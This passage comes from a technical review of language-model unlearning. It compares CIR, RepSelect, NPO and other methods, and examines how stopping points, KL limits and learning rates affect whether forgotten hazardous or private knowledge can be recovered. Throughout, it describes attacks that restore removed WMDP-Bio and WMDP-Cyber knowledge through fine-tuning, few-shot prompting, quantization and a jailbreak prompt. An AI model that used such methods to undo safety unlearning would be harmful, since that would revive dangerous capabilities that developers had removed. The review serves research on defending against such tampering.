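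That one-point result weakens their reading of Deeb and Roger. With a limit of 0.1 percent, GradDiff would probably have left nothing for the attacker to recover, because the model would have unlearned almost nothing. A strict limit helps only if the method can do most of the unlearning before reaching it.

Sondej and Yang report that CIR's reduction in accuracy, measured after relearning, was 30 times the best baseline's on WMDP-Cyber and 80 times on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark, with 30 times less disruption. The disruption figure is the ratio of the two limits. The accuracy ratios are large because the baselines reduced accuracy so little. A fall from about 64 percent to chance on WMDP-Bio would be 39 points, so a factor of 80 means the best baseline lowered accuracy by half a point or less.

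In one Circuit Breakers run on WMDP-Cyber, accuracy fell and then abruptly rose again as the retain term undid the earlier forgetting. Sondej and Yang went back to the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy, and so the best forget score, but it was even less robust to attack.

Sondej and Yang also let CIR continue until WikiText loss had risen by 1 percent, but this lowered accuracy after relearning very little. One possible explanation is that accuracy was already near chance and had no room to fall. They respond that unlearning was still under way, because the probability of generating the forgotten answers kept falling. But they measure recovery only by multiple-choice accuracy, so it is unclear whether that further drop in probability would have survived relearning.

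### An outside test of CIR

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested CIR, gradient ascent and NPO on the same model and questions. They also tested their own method, MCU, which removes the leading components inside the loss. They ran each method until accuracy on the forget set was near chance, however much WikiText loss rose, then applied Deeb and Roger's form of relearning attack. The table gives the WMDP-Cyber results, and its last column shows the share of lost accuracy that relearning restored.

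| Method | Rise in WikiText loss | MMLU | Accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| Ascent + cross-entropy | 50.3% | 61.3 | 25.1 → 57.0 | 98% |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 57.8% | 60.6 | 23.9 → 57.1 | 99% |
| RMU | 20.7% | 52.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 90% |
| MLP loss | 13.2% | 61.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 94% |
| RMU + CIR | 0.6% | 64.1 | 28.0 → 50.5 | 76% |
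| MLP loss + CIR | 0.1% | 65.0 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 45% |
| MLP loss + CIR + MCU | 0.1% | 64.7 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 18% |

These results support much of what Sondej and Yang argue. Ascent and NPO did a great deal of damage to the model, and relearning undid nearly all of the forgetting they produced. The methods that disrupted the model least resisted relearning best.

They do not support the claim that forgetting without disruption is safe. In a separate comparison, Xiao and colleagues took a CIR checkpoint whose WikiText loss had risen by only 0.01 percent. Relearning raised its accuracy from 23.6 to 38.9 percent. Under the two-phase rule, relearning should have undone almost none of the forgetting in a run that far below the line. The rule uses retain loss instead of WikiText loss, so the checkpoint could have crossed the line on the retain set even though its WikiText loss barely rose. However,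 Sondej and Yang also saw substantial recovery on WMDP-Cyber within their own limit.

They attribute part of it to questions that a model can guess. The correct answer was the longest option in 52 percent of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but in only 14 percent of the other seven. A model that learns from the attack data to pick long, detailed answers will score better without recovering any knowledge. But the sample is tiny, and the 14 percent represents a single question. Guessing also doesn't easily explain why adding MCU lowered post-relearning accuracy from 38.9 to 32.6 percent when starting accuracy and WikiText loss were nearly the same.

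Xiao and colleagues doubt that CIR works for the reason its inventors give. They think the important property of a direction is its curvature, meaning how steeply the relearning loss bends along it. In their simplified model, if unlearning moved the weights by a distance e(0) along a direction with curvature λ, then after T relearning steps at learning rate η the remaining distance is

e(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T · e(0)

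After a hundred steps, less than 1 percent of the edit remains if ηλ = 0.05, compared with 95 percent if ηλ = 0.0005. On this account, CIR's edit lasts because it lies in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and shared facts matter only to the extent that they make a direction steep. The calculation treats the loss surface as a fixed bowl, so it is at best a rough guide to a real relearning run.

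It does show how much depends on the attacker. The learning rate η and the curvature λ appear only as a product, so a tenfold increase in the learning rate speeds up the reversal of an edit as much as a tenfold increase in curvature would. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested could prevent relearning on WMDP-Bio when the search over learning rates was wide enough. So an edit that seems permanent under one attack may only be slow to reverse.

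### RepSelect

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), the successor to CIR, puts more weight on where an edit lies than on how much it disrupts. It still enforces a strict limit on disruption, but measures it by the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models on WikiText and stops when that exceeds 0.01. Sondej et al. find this measure less noisy than a change in loss, and it rises almost steadily during unlearning.

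The experiments compared RepSelect with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on three models and five datasets. Three of the datasets cover knowledge, and the other two cover tendencies (flattery and encouraging cruelty to animals). Each method had 30 tuning trials for each model and dataset, scored by the probability of the unwanted answers after relearning. This removed a disadvantage that baselines have in most published comparisons, where they are chosen by a forget metric that ignores recovery. RepSelect still lowered the probability after relearning 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline, with a median of 10.

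Relearning is not the main source of that gap. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's per-token probability, in percent, for the correct answers on WMDP-Bio.

| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on other WMDP-Bio facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on biology web text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| 4-bit quantization | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

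Before the attack, NPO was 2.3 points below the original and RepSelect was 14.0 points below. After fine-tuning on other WMDP-Bio facts, the differences were 2.0 and 13.0 points. Both methods kept most of their drop, and RepSelect's remaining drop was 6.5 times as large as NPO's because it had forgotten about six times as much within the limit. This fits the idea that forgetting within a strict limit survives fine-tuning, even with NPO. Quantization reversed more of NPO's forgetting, leaving only 0.7 of its 2.3 points.

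The idea fails on animal cruelty, and a strict limit alone evidently does not make an edit deep. Within the same KL limit, baselines on Llama-3.1-8B made the harmful responses about as unlikely as RepSelect did, but fine-tuning then completely reversed the baselines' forgetting. Prompting could also reverse forgetting. In a separate search on WMDP-Bio, NPO cut the model's score from 0.495 to 0.139, and five worked examples in the prompt brought it back to 0.511.

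RepSelect's edit was also much weaker on this dataset. After relearning, Llama-3.1-8B gave the harmful responses a per-token probability of 0.178, higher than the original model's 0.156 before any attack. RepSelect still did better than the baselines, because the same fine-tuning also makes the original model more harmful. But an effect many times larger than the baselines' can still be small enough to leave most of the behavior in place. Sondej and colleagues point out that per-token differences compound. A 13 percent reduction per token leaves a 50-token response with about 0.1 percent of its original probability, since 0.87^50 ≈ 0.001. That applies to one exact wording, and the model could express the same advice in many others.

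### The directions the attacker restores

Sondej and colleagues explain the difference by comparing weight updates. They took the principal components of the forget-set activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured what share of each update, within the components they analyzed, fell in the top 50. The share was 34 percent for a fine-tuning attacker, 33 to 41 percent for the baselines and about 6 percent for RepSelect. On a Qwen model, it was 50 to 62 percent for the attacker and baselines and about 4 percent for RepSelect. The baselines therefore change the model largely along the same directions as fine-tuning.

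They call these top directions shared because ordinary biology text also varies strongly along them, and because they correspond to broad terms such as "virus" and common words such as "the". The label needs some care, because in relative terms the forget set uses the top ten directions about four times as heavily as the retain set, while the two are nearly even in the lowest group. Disturbing the top directions therefore does the most damage, but it is less clear that the lower ones are specific to the forget set.

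A more direct test restricted the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time. Updates in the lower bands generally caused more forgetting and less recovery. For Qwen on animal cruelty, updates in the upper bands caused more forgetting at first, but it was less resistant to relearning. A practitioner who chose between those edits by forget score would have picked the shallower one. The selection argument predicts this kind of mistake, although it concerns the choice between stopping points, not directions.

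Overlap with the attacker cannot be the whole explanation either. Sondej and colleagues built an attack that avoids the top 512 directions and trains only in the remaining ones, where RepSelect makes most of its changes. This attack raised the answer probability on WMDP-Bio from 2.0 to only 2.7 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.8 percent. The attack may have recovered little because facts about other pathogens contain little that would restore the missing ones.

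### Run length and the KL limit

RepSelect itself hardly has a run length. It first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set, to bring out behavior that the model would otherwise suppress. It then passes through the forget set once, adds up the gradients without applying them, weakens the leading directions and makes a single update. The weakening depends on each direction's singular value, a measure of its strength in the summed gradient. For each of the top 512 directions, the method multiplies the component by

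λ(min) / λᵢ

where λᵢ is the direction's singular value and λ(min) is the smallest of the 512. Because it does this on both the activation side and the gradient side, a direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps 1/400 of its strength and ends up 20 times weaker than it. The developer can store the finished update and scale it up or down until the model reaches the KL limit.

Sondej and colleagues arrived at this design because their early searches kept choosing runs of one or two epochs. Longer runs forgot more before the attack, so a selection rule based on the forget metric would have preferred them, but they were less robust after the attack. Sondej and colleagues infer that later updates are less durable than earlier ones. This goes further than the result from the 50 CIR runs, in which continuing past the line wasted utility but did not raise recovery above its level at the line.

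The published support for this claim is thin. Sondej and colleagues give no scores for the early runs, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their searches could also vary the learning rate along with run length, and under a fixed KL limit a longer run usually has to take smaller steps. Sondej and colleagues later compared the single update with the best multi-epoch version, which showed no consistent gain but was not clearly worse. The multi-epoch version used an NPO loss because repeated steps with the original ascent loss were unstable, so the comparison changed both the objective and the number of epochs. In other experiments, covered in a later section, later checkpoints were harder to reverse.

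Their sweep of the KL limit is also evidence against this view. For Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP-Bio, they took the best settings from the search at 0.01 and ran each method for up to 100 epochs, until it reached limits between 0.003 and 0.3. RepSelect's answer probability after relearning was 7.7 percent at 0.003, 3.8 percent in the main test at 0.01, and 0.5 percent at 0.3. If relearning simply reversed the later updates, this probability should have stopped falling as the limit was loosened.

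The lowest relearned probabilities may partly reflect collapse, since RepSelect's MMLU accuracy fell from 0.713 in the original model to 0.614 at a limit of 0.1 and 0.494 at 0.3. Collapse also kept recovery low in the relearning attacks of *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. But MMLU accuracy stayed between 0.687 and 0.704 at every limit up to 0.03, and the relearned probability had already halved between 0.003 and 0.01. In that range, a looser limit gave a deeper edit with little loss of accuracy. CIR's test at 1 percent could have missed such a gain, because multiple-choice accuracy stops falling at chance while answer probability can keep falling.

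The baselines gained much less from looser limits. None got below 11.0 percent after relearning at any limit, although their MMLU accuracy stayed between 0.68 and 0.72. Something other than the loss of general knowledge was keeping their edits shallow, so relaxing the limit would not have been enough to deepen them.

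## The view that the retrained model should set the stopping point

Another view is that an unlearned model should behave like the retrained reference. By this standard, unlearning has stopped too early if the model still recites a deleted article, and too late if the model gives the article a far lower probability than the reference does, even if its utility is intact.

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that the right amount of forgetting depends on the purpose. If the goal is to remove a harmful bias, the model should never repeat the labels in the forget set, so the highest possible error on that set is best. The error should be only as high as the retrained model's when the goal is to delete a user's data.

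### When a high loss gives the forget set away

Membership-inference attacks often treat a low loss on a text as a sign that the model trained on it. Unlearning raises the loss, but a loss far above that of comparable unseen text identifies the text just as well. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis model, where anyone who can tell that a patient's record was used in training can link the patient to the disease.

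The membership-inference score in MUSE, PrivLeak, covers both errors:

PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) / AUC of reference

Here the AUC measures how well a loss-based measure separates forget-set articles from unseen ones. It is 0.5 if the two groups look alike, near 0 if the forget-set articles nearly always have lower loss, and near 1 if they nearly always have higher loss. On the news task, the original model's score is close to −100, while ascent with cross-entropy scored 108.1 and NPO with cross-entropy 105.8. Since the reference's AUC was 0.47, a score of 108 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. An attacker could therefore pick out the unlearned articles almost as reliably as before by looking for high losses instead of low ones.

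Both methods stayed near −96, close to the original model, when a KL term replaced cross-entropy. Plain ascent scored 5.2, near the reference's score of zero, but that model had collapsed. Forgotten articles are unlikely to stand out in a model that predicts every text badly. Yin and colleagues also found that Margin Calibration often overshot on membership tests.

A model can match the reference's accuracy and still treat individual examples differently, as *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out, so matching the reference on average is not enough. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) describes a more exact attack. The attacker builds some models that have unlearned an example and others that never trained on it, then checks which group the target model resembles more on that example.

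Overshoot can leave people worse off than no unlearning at all. Kurmanji and colleagues made an image classifier forget 100 pictures from one class. A simple attack for telling these pictures from unseen ones was 65.3 percent accurate before unlearning and 78.0 percent accurate afterward. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

Their remedy, called rewinding, saves a checkpoint after every epoch and runs to the end. It then measures the final model's error on unseen pictures of the same class and returns to the checkpoint whose forget-set error is closest to that error. This lowered the attack's accuracy to 58.7 percent, compared with 54.0 percent for the retrained reference. In the other three settings compared, rewinding kept the last checkpoint.

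### Restoration compared with suppression

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (July 2026), Yang and Yeung measured how far gradient ascent and NPO end up from a retrained reference. They trained nine models of at most 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget and four to retain. They then built the reference by repeating the training without the four to forget. Going back to the model from before this training would have removed the retained facts too. Its loss on them was 6.6, compared with 2.4 for the reference.

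They compared two restoration methods against gradient ascent and NPO, each used with a retain term. KL reversion trains the model to match the earlier model's predictions on the forget-set facts and to keep its own current predictions on the retained facts. Task-vector negation trains a copy of the earlier model on the forget-set facts alone, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the current model.

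The table gives the KL divergence between each unlearned model's predictions and the reference's, where zero means they are identical. For the invented facts, the figures are averages over forget-set and retained answers, and methods are compared at matched levels of forgetting. The TOFU test used Forget10 and the Phi-1.5 model, with KL reversion as the restoration method.

| Setting | Restoration | Ascent and NPO |
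|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | about 2–4 | about 5–7 |
| TOFU | about 0.1 | 0.7–1.2 |

The gap on the invented facts remained after Yang and Yeung tried 32 combinations of settings for ascent and NPO. Both methods pushed the forget-set loss far above the reference's. Their loss on the retained facts also fell close to zero, far below the reference's 2.4, because the retain term made the models fit those facts much more closely than retraining would. The KL measure reflects both differences. All the methods trained for about the same number of steps, so the study does not show whether stopping ascent or NPO earlier would have closed the gap.

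KL reversion also copied from a model that had never been trained on the forget set. A practitioner has such a model only if the unwanted knowledge came from fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) proves a related limit. Undoing fine-tuning removes what it taught without reducing the earlier model's abilities, but under the proof's assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge always reduces performance on other data.

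Yang and Yeung then checked their own measure and found that it gives better scores to models with leftover knowledge. The measure tests a model only on wordings seen in training. On new wordings, the models it rated adequate had a loss on the forgotten facts 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. Yang and Yeung also compared each model's loss on forgotten facts with its loss on invented facts it had never seen, adjusting both for the earlier model's losses. By this test, 77 to 87 percent of the models from KL reversion, ascent and NPO still retained forget-set knowledge. General damage can therefore raise a model's loss on everything while the model still favors the forgotten facts over comparable unseen ones.

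A stopping rule can at best aim for a range, because the retrained model also varies from one retraining to the next. When Yang and Yeung retrained it several times, nine in ten of the differences in loss on individual facts were below 0.93 nats in the typical model family and below 2.92 nats in the noisiest.

### Target bands in H2DF

Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, an October paper, builds such a range into the loss. Each forget-set example has a lower target a and an upper target b. If s is the model's current loss per token on the example, training minimizes

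h(a − s) + γ · h(s − b)

Here h is the same smoothed hinge as in Margin Calibration, with τ in place of 1/κ.

The first term pushes s up while s is below a, and the second pushes it down once s is above b. Yao illustrates this with a memorized answer that starts at a loss of 0.4 and has a band from 1.4 to 2.2. With the settings from the MUSE experiments (τ = 0.25, γ = 0.5), the net upward push is 0.98 at the start and 0.08 at a loss of 1.8. It turns downward at a loss of about 1.9 and reaches −0.48 at 3.0. Gradient ascent would push upward with a strength of 1 throughout.

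Yao sets the targets before training, from the original model's losses on unseen text with similar features, such as length. For MUSE news, the lower target is the median of these losses and the upper target is the 90th percentile. At each saved checkpoint, Yao measures the share of validation examples from the forget set whose losses are still below their lower targets, and keeps the checkpoint where this share is closest to 50 percent. Yao calls this rule a heuristic, but it has a rationale because the lower target is a median. If the unseen text is well matched to the forget set, a model that never trained on the forget set should have losses below the lower targets on about half of those examples.

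The first row of the table follows from the choice of percentiles, and the others are Yao's measurements.

| Run | Below lower target | Inside band | Above upper target | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for matched unseen text | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
| Both targets, step 40 (selected) | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30.0% | 1.60 |
| Both targets, step 50 | 28.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% | 1.85 |
| Lower target only, step 40 | 43.5% | 9.5% | 47.0% | 1.79 |
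| Lower target only, step 50 | 12.5% | 8.0% | 79.5% | 2.17 |

The upper target reduced overshoot, and so did stopping ten steps earlier. But the selected checkpoint still had three times the expected share of examples above the band and less than a third of the expected share inside it. A rule that counts only examples below the lower target does not detect this. A fixed number of steps could not replace the rule, because with another random seed, 93 percent of examples were still below their lower targets at step 50.

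The selected model's recitation score fell from 57.4 to 20.7, almost exactly the 20.8 of MUSE's retrained reference. Yet its PrivLeak score was −96.5, close to the original model's, so an attacker could still identify the forget-set articles almost perfectly. This is probably because Yao fixes the targets using the original model. In the full evaluation, unlearning raised the loss by 0.98 on the forget set, but also by 0.91 on the retain set. If it raised the loss on unseen articles by a similar amount, a forget-set article could reach its target and still have a lower loss than unseen articles in the unlearned model.

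### Stand-ins for the reference

Developers of large models rarely have a retrained reference, so these methods have to estimate how one would behave. Kurmanji and colleagues avoid stale targets by measuring the unlearned model's error on unseen pictures. *FaLW* (2026), another method for classifiers, estimates its target during unlearning. It treats an example as over-forgotten when the model's confidence in the true class drops well below its usual confidence on unseen examples of that class. Jang and colleagues also derive their forget thresholds from unseen text, but these only limit how much a model may remember, so a model that has forgotten too much still passes. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) propose a rule that ends training without evaluating checkpoints on separate tasks.

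Loss on unseen data can be a poor substitute for the retrained model's loss on the forget set. TOFU's answers share a style, so a model that never saw the forget-set authors can still partly predict the answers about them. Yang and Yeung put the retrained model's loss on these answers at roughly 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 for new question-and-answer pairs. Unlearning until the forget-set loss matched the loss on the new pairs would overshoot the retrained model's loss by at least six nats.

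Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, a November paper, explain why suppression can go too far even when it targets the right answers. Retained data may support an answer that also appears in the forget set. Let ρ be the probability that the reference gives to a group of answers, and α the most that the unlearned model may give to the same group. If α is below ρ, they prove that

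total variation distance from the reference ≥ ρ − α

If the retrained model would answer "novelist" 20 percent of the time, an unlearned model that gives this answer 1 percent of the time is off by at least 0.19, and suppressing the answer further raises this minimum. For such answers, suppression should stop at the retrained model's rate, ρ, but nobody knows ρ without retraining.

Cong and colleagues therefore estimate a correction instead of choosing a stopping point. They train two small assistant models, one on the forget set plus similar retained examples and the other on only those retained examples. Their method, EASE, subtracts the first assistant's logits from the original model's and adds the second's, each with its own weight. On Forget05, they compared the distribution of the ratios behind TOFU's forget quality with the reference model's. The KL divergence was 0.016 for EASE and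 0.268 for SimNPO, so EASE matched the reference more closely. But EASE doesn't change the original model's weights, so anyone who has them can omit the correction and recover everything.

### Privacy and safety aims

Changing a model's weights until its outputs almost perfectly match those of a retrained model does not guarantee a deep edit either. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference's predictions on both languages until the difference approached zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference. A randomly initialized model trained on the same predictions learned about as slowly as the reference. They found the same pattern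 when the skill to be forgotten was multiplication and division.

These models are small, and a language is a much broader target than a set of facts, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. But the experiment shows that matching the reference's outputs does not prove the knowledge is gone. Yang and Yeung built a simpler counterexample by taking a model that still had the knowledge and subtracting 10 from the logits of the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of 45 cases, the model passed every test they ran on its outputs.

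How much it matters to match the retrained model depends on the aim. For privacy, an observer should be unable to tell that the data was ever used in training, so the forget-set loss should end level with the loss on comparable unseen data. Raising the loss further creates a new trace. Matching the outputs is still not enough if an attacker can recover the private text by fine-tuning the model. Some deletion requests may require less. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) notes that when the complaint is lack of consent, removing the person's data from training might be enough, even if the model can still infer things about them from other people's data.

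A developer who removes knowledge about pathogens for safety usually has no reason to hide the removal, so a suspiciously high loss does no harm in itself. The important measure is how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge. If extra unlearning steps make recovery harder without reducing utility, the developer has no reason to stop at the retrained model's loss.

Even a retrained model may not be safe enough, because a model can reconstruct content missing from its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It can still draw something resembling Mickey Mouse, because its training data includes people's own photographs of him. A language model might similarly piece together a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry.

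*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides a rare large-scale reference for unlearning hazardous knowledge because it includes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with and without filtering. The strong filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main pretraining stage. The version that the paper describes as having state-of-the-art resistance to tampering combines this filtering with two other defenses, one of which is Circuit Breakers. For safety, developers may therefore want more protection than training without the hazardous documents provides.

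## Whether longer unlearning is harder to reverse

The views described so far differ on what happens to an edit when unlearning continues. The case against stopping rules holds only if the extra steps make the edit deeper. Yin and colleagues expect no change once the forget and retain terms balance, and Sondej and colleagues expect relearning to undo the later steps most easily. Several experiments bear on this because relearning starts from more than one stage of unlearning, or from weaker and stronger versions of it.

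### Recovery from successive checkpoints

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, ran an early test of this kind on TOFU. They used gradient ascent to make the small Phi-1.5 model forget the ten authors in Forget05, saving checkpoints along the way. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on question-and-answer pairs that mention only one book by each author, and asked it for the titles of the others. A Phi-1.5 model that had never seen TOFU named none of those titles after the same fine-tuning, so any correct title had to come from knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

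Relearning recovered titles more than 70 percent of the time from the earliest checkpoints, and less often from later ones. For the checkpoint after 30 ascent steps, the rate was 40 percent after 30 relearning steps and 20 percent after 60. At a batch size of four, 30 ascent steps cover less than one pass through the 200 forget-set pairs, but the model was already writing gibberish. When prompted for one author's books, it produced "Tensor Law" and then a string of "Yes" and "His name". Hu and colleagues report no utility scores for these checkpoints, so we cannot tell how much of the fall in recovery comes from deeper forgetting and how much from general damage to the model.

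That doubt applies less to their second task. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter text, then unlearned it by training on alternative labels, which replace names and other identifying words with generic ones. Training can converge on these ordinary targets, and the unlearned model still gave fluent wrong answers, such as "Emily" for Hermione Granger. The relearning text left out every sentence containing either of her names. Recovery again exceeded 70 percent from shallow checkpoints and was lower from later ones. But all ten test questions have the same answer, so the result concerns a single name, and they again don't report utility at each checkpoint.

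### The same 50 steps, tested two ways

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of unlearning and relearning steps together at a fixed learning rate. They unlearned Forget05 from a Llama-2-7B chat model with ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between pushing the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and holding it to them on the retain set. They tested the model by asking for the full names of the authors in Forget05.

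They relearned from two kinds of data. The first has other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, so it contains the names themselves. The second has questions about the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, about eight passes through the forget set, relearning on questions about the same authors recovered no names even after many steps, but relearning on questions about different authors recovered some within a few. The retrained reference model produced none of the names after either kind of relearning, so the unlearned model must still have held them in its weights. A tester who had only questions about the same authors would have wrongly concluded that 50 steps had made the edit deep.

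Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra steps suppressing the template words in each answer, such as "The full name of the author is", as well as the name itself. As ascent continued, the loss on template words grew relative to the loss on names. Fine-tuning on questions in the same format restores the template, and the name comes back with it, much as restoring the shared switch in the earlier toy model brings back all the answers.

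Rewording the forget-set questions in varied ways before unlearning kept the two losses in balance, and no names came back after 50 steps. It also preserved more utility, partly because it needed fewer steps. On the retain set, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones was 0.41, compared with 0.10 for the original wording. With the original wording, names returned even though the model had lost most of its retain-set performance, so damage to a model does not prove that its knowledge is gone.

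### Higher learning rates and repeated requests

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, covered a much wider range of unlearning strengths. They call forgetting catastrophic if it greatly lowers accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set, and non-catastrophic if retain accuracy barely moves. Forgetting is reversible if relearning brings forget accuracy back to about its original level, and irreversible if a large drop remains. Combining these gives four regimes:

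- reversible and catastrophic, where the whole model fails but fine-tuning revives it
- reversible and non-catastrophic, where only the forget set suffers, and only until somebody fine-tunes the model
- irreversible and catastrophic, where the model is permanently ruined
- irreversible and non-catastrophic, where the content is gone and the rest of the model still works.

The last of these outcomes is the goal. Xu and colleagues saw it only in a special test of a method that updates selected weights, which the next section covers.

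In their main experiments, they had Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over a series of requests, each of which added new data to forget. After the last request, they fine-tuned the model on everything it had unlearned. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set.

| Method | Learning rate | Requests | Forget accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Retain accuracy, unlearned → relearned |
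|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 0.000003 | 100 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 |
| Ascent | 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Ascent | 0.00003 | 6 | 36.3 → 70.5 | 36.1 → 58.7 |
| Ascent | 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| NPO | 0.000003 | 100 | 78.3 → 81.2 | 64.1 → 65.5 |
| NPO | 0.000005 | 100 | 51.0 → 82.7 | 52.3 → 65.5 |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 6 | 71.6 → 71.2 | 59.4 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 100 | 37.8 → 57.0 | 37.9 → 45.6 |

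At the two lower rates, 100 requests of gradient ascent wrecked the model, but relearning repaired it almost completely. At the highest rate, relearning repaired none of the damage. NPO did less damage throughout, but at the highest rate relearning still repaired only part of it.

Forget accuracy before relearning did little to predict how much of it relearning would restore. In three other models that went through 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent, forget accuracy fell below 1.5 at a learning rate of 0.000006, and relearning brought it back to between 76 and 80. At a learning rate of 0.00005, it fell to about zero and recovered to less than 4.

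The boundaries between the regimes are loose because Xu and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. They class NPO after six requests at the highest rate as reversible and non-catastrophic, even though relearning did not change forget accuracy, which stayed nearly eight points below the original.

None of these comparisons varies run length alone. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, and a larger step can change the model in ways that many small ones would not. Increasing the number of requests at a fixed learning rate comes closer to isolating run length. Ascent at a rate of 0.00003 was mostly reversible after six requests and irreversible after 100. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern at 0.000005 when the forget set was mathematical reasoning. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, fell from 80.1 to zero in both cases, and relearning restored it to 77.8 after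 six requests but not at all after 100. However, each request adds new data to forget, so these results don't show whether training for ten epochs on one forget set is harder to reverse than training for five.

Xu and colleagues offer an intuition for why recovery might fail past some point. Take a network of two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and ignore everything nonlinear. If unlearning adds E₁ and E₂, the network computes

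(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂W₁ + E₂E₁

Doubling both changes doubles the two middle terms and quadruples the last. Small edits therefore act almost separately in each layer, while large ones interact, and a deep network has more of these interactions. This makes a change of behavior at high learning rates plausible, but it does not predict the learning rate at which the change occurs, or whether performance on the forget set drops more than performance on anything else.

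### How far the activations move

Three measurements of the model's internal activations and weights support the same division:

- **Mean PCA distance.** For each layer, Xu and colleagues find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most. They measure how far unlearning shifts the average activation within that plane, then average over layers.
- **Centered kernel alignment.** This compares how a layer relates different inputs to one another before and after unlearning. A score of 1 means the pattern is unchanged.
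- **Fisher information.** This estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, from the squared gradients.

For gradient ascent with 100 requests, the PCA distance on forget-set inputs was 9.6 and 11.5 at the two lower learning rates and 133 at the highest. Relearning reduced the first two to 2.1 and 1.4, but the third only to 105. Kernel alignment also recovered after mild unlearning, but the most aggressive runs brought it close to zero in most layers, and relearning did not restore it. Sensitivity in the middle and deep layers dropped by several orders of magnitude and did not recover.

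These measurements show that task accuracy can collapse while most of the model's internal structure stays intact, which is why ascent at the lower rates was easy to reverse. They are weaker evidence about the forget set in particular, because the whole model changed at the highest rate. The distance there was 121 on retain-set inputs, nearly the same as on the forget set.

A larger activation distance does not always mean a deeper edit. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000005 shifted the activations by 2.56, and relearning restored forget accuracy to 77.2. NPO at a learning rate of 0.00006 shifted them by only 1.26, but relearning restored forget accuracy only to 43.6. The distance separates weak ascent from strong ascent but can rank two methods in the wrong order, which matters when using it to choose checkpoints.

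### Collapsed models that only fine-tuning revives

Fine-tuning can recover forgotten knowledge that lighter attempts miss. Xu and colleagues took a Yi-6B model whose forget accuracy had fallen to zero after 100 unlearning requests, using gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000006. They quantized it to 4 bits, paraphrased the inputs, added a jailbreak prompt and supplied five examples from the forget set. Forget accuracy never rose above 0.03 percent. Fine-tuning on the forget set raised it to 78.2 percent.

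This suggests another possible explanation for why the model trained by ascent alone still scored zero at 4 bits in the earlier quantization results. The model could have collapsed in a way that fine-tuning would have reversed.

### Destroyed ability mistaken for deep forgetting

A ruined model is slow to relearn anything. Xu and colleagues define irreversible forgetting using only the forget set, so a model that can no longer learn to predict text counts as having forgotten irreversibly. The model unlearned with ascent at the highest rate is the obvious example. After relearning, its forget accuracy stayed at 2.1, but its retain accuracy also stayed at 1.8, even though the retain set was not a target of unlearning.

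Comparing accuracy on the forget and retain sets after relearning is a rough way to tell selective forgetting from general damage. If an edit has specifically removed the forget set, retain accuracy should recover more than forget accuracy. The table shows each relearned score at a learning rate of 0.00003 as a share of the original model's score. AltPO penalizes the forgotten answer and rewards alternative ones.

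| Method | Forget accuracy regained | Retain accuracy regained | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| NPO | 72% | 70% | −3 |
| UNDIAL | 78% | 92% | 14 |
| AltPO | 66% | 90% | 23 |
| RMU | 58% | 87% | 29 |
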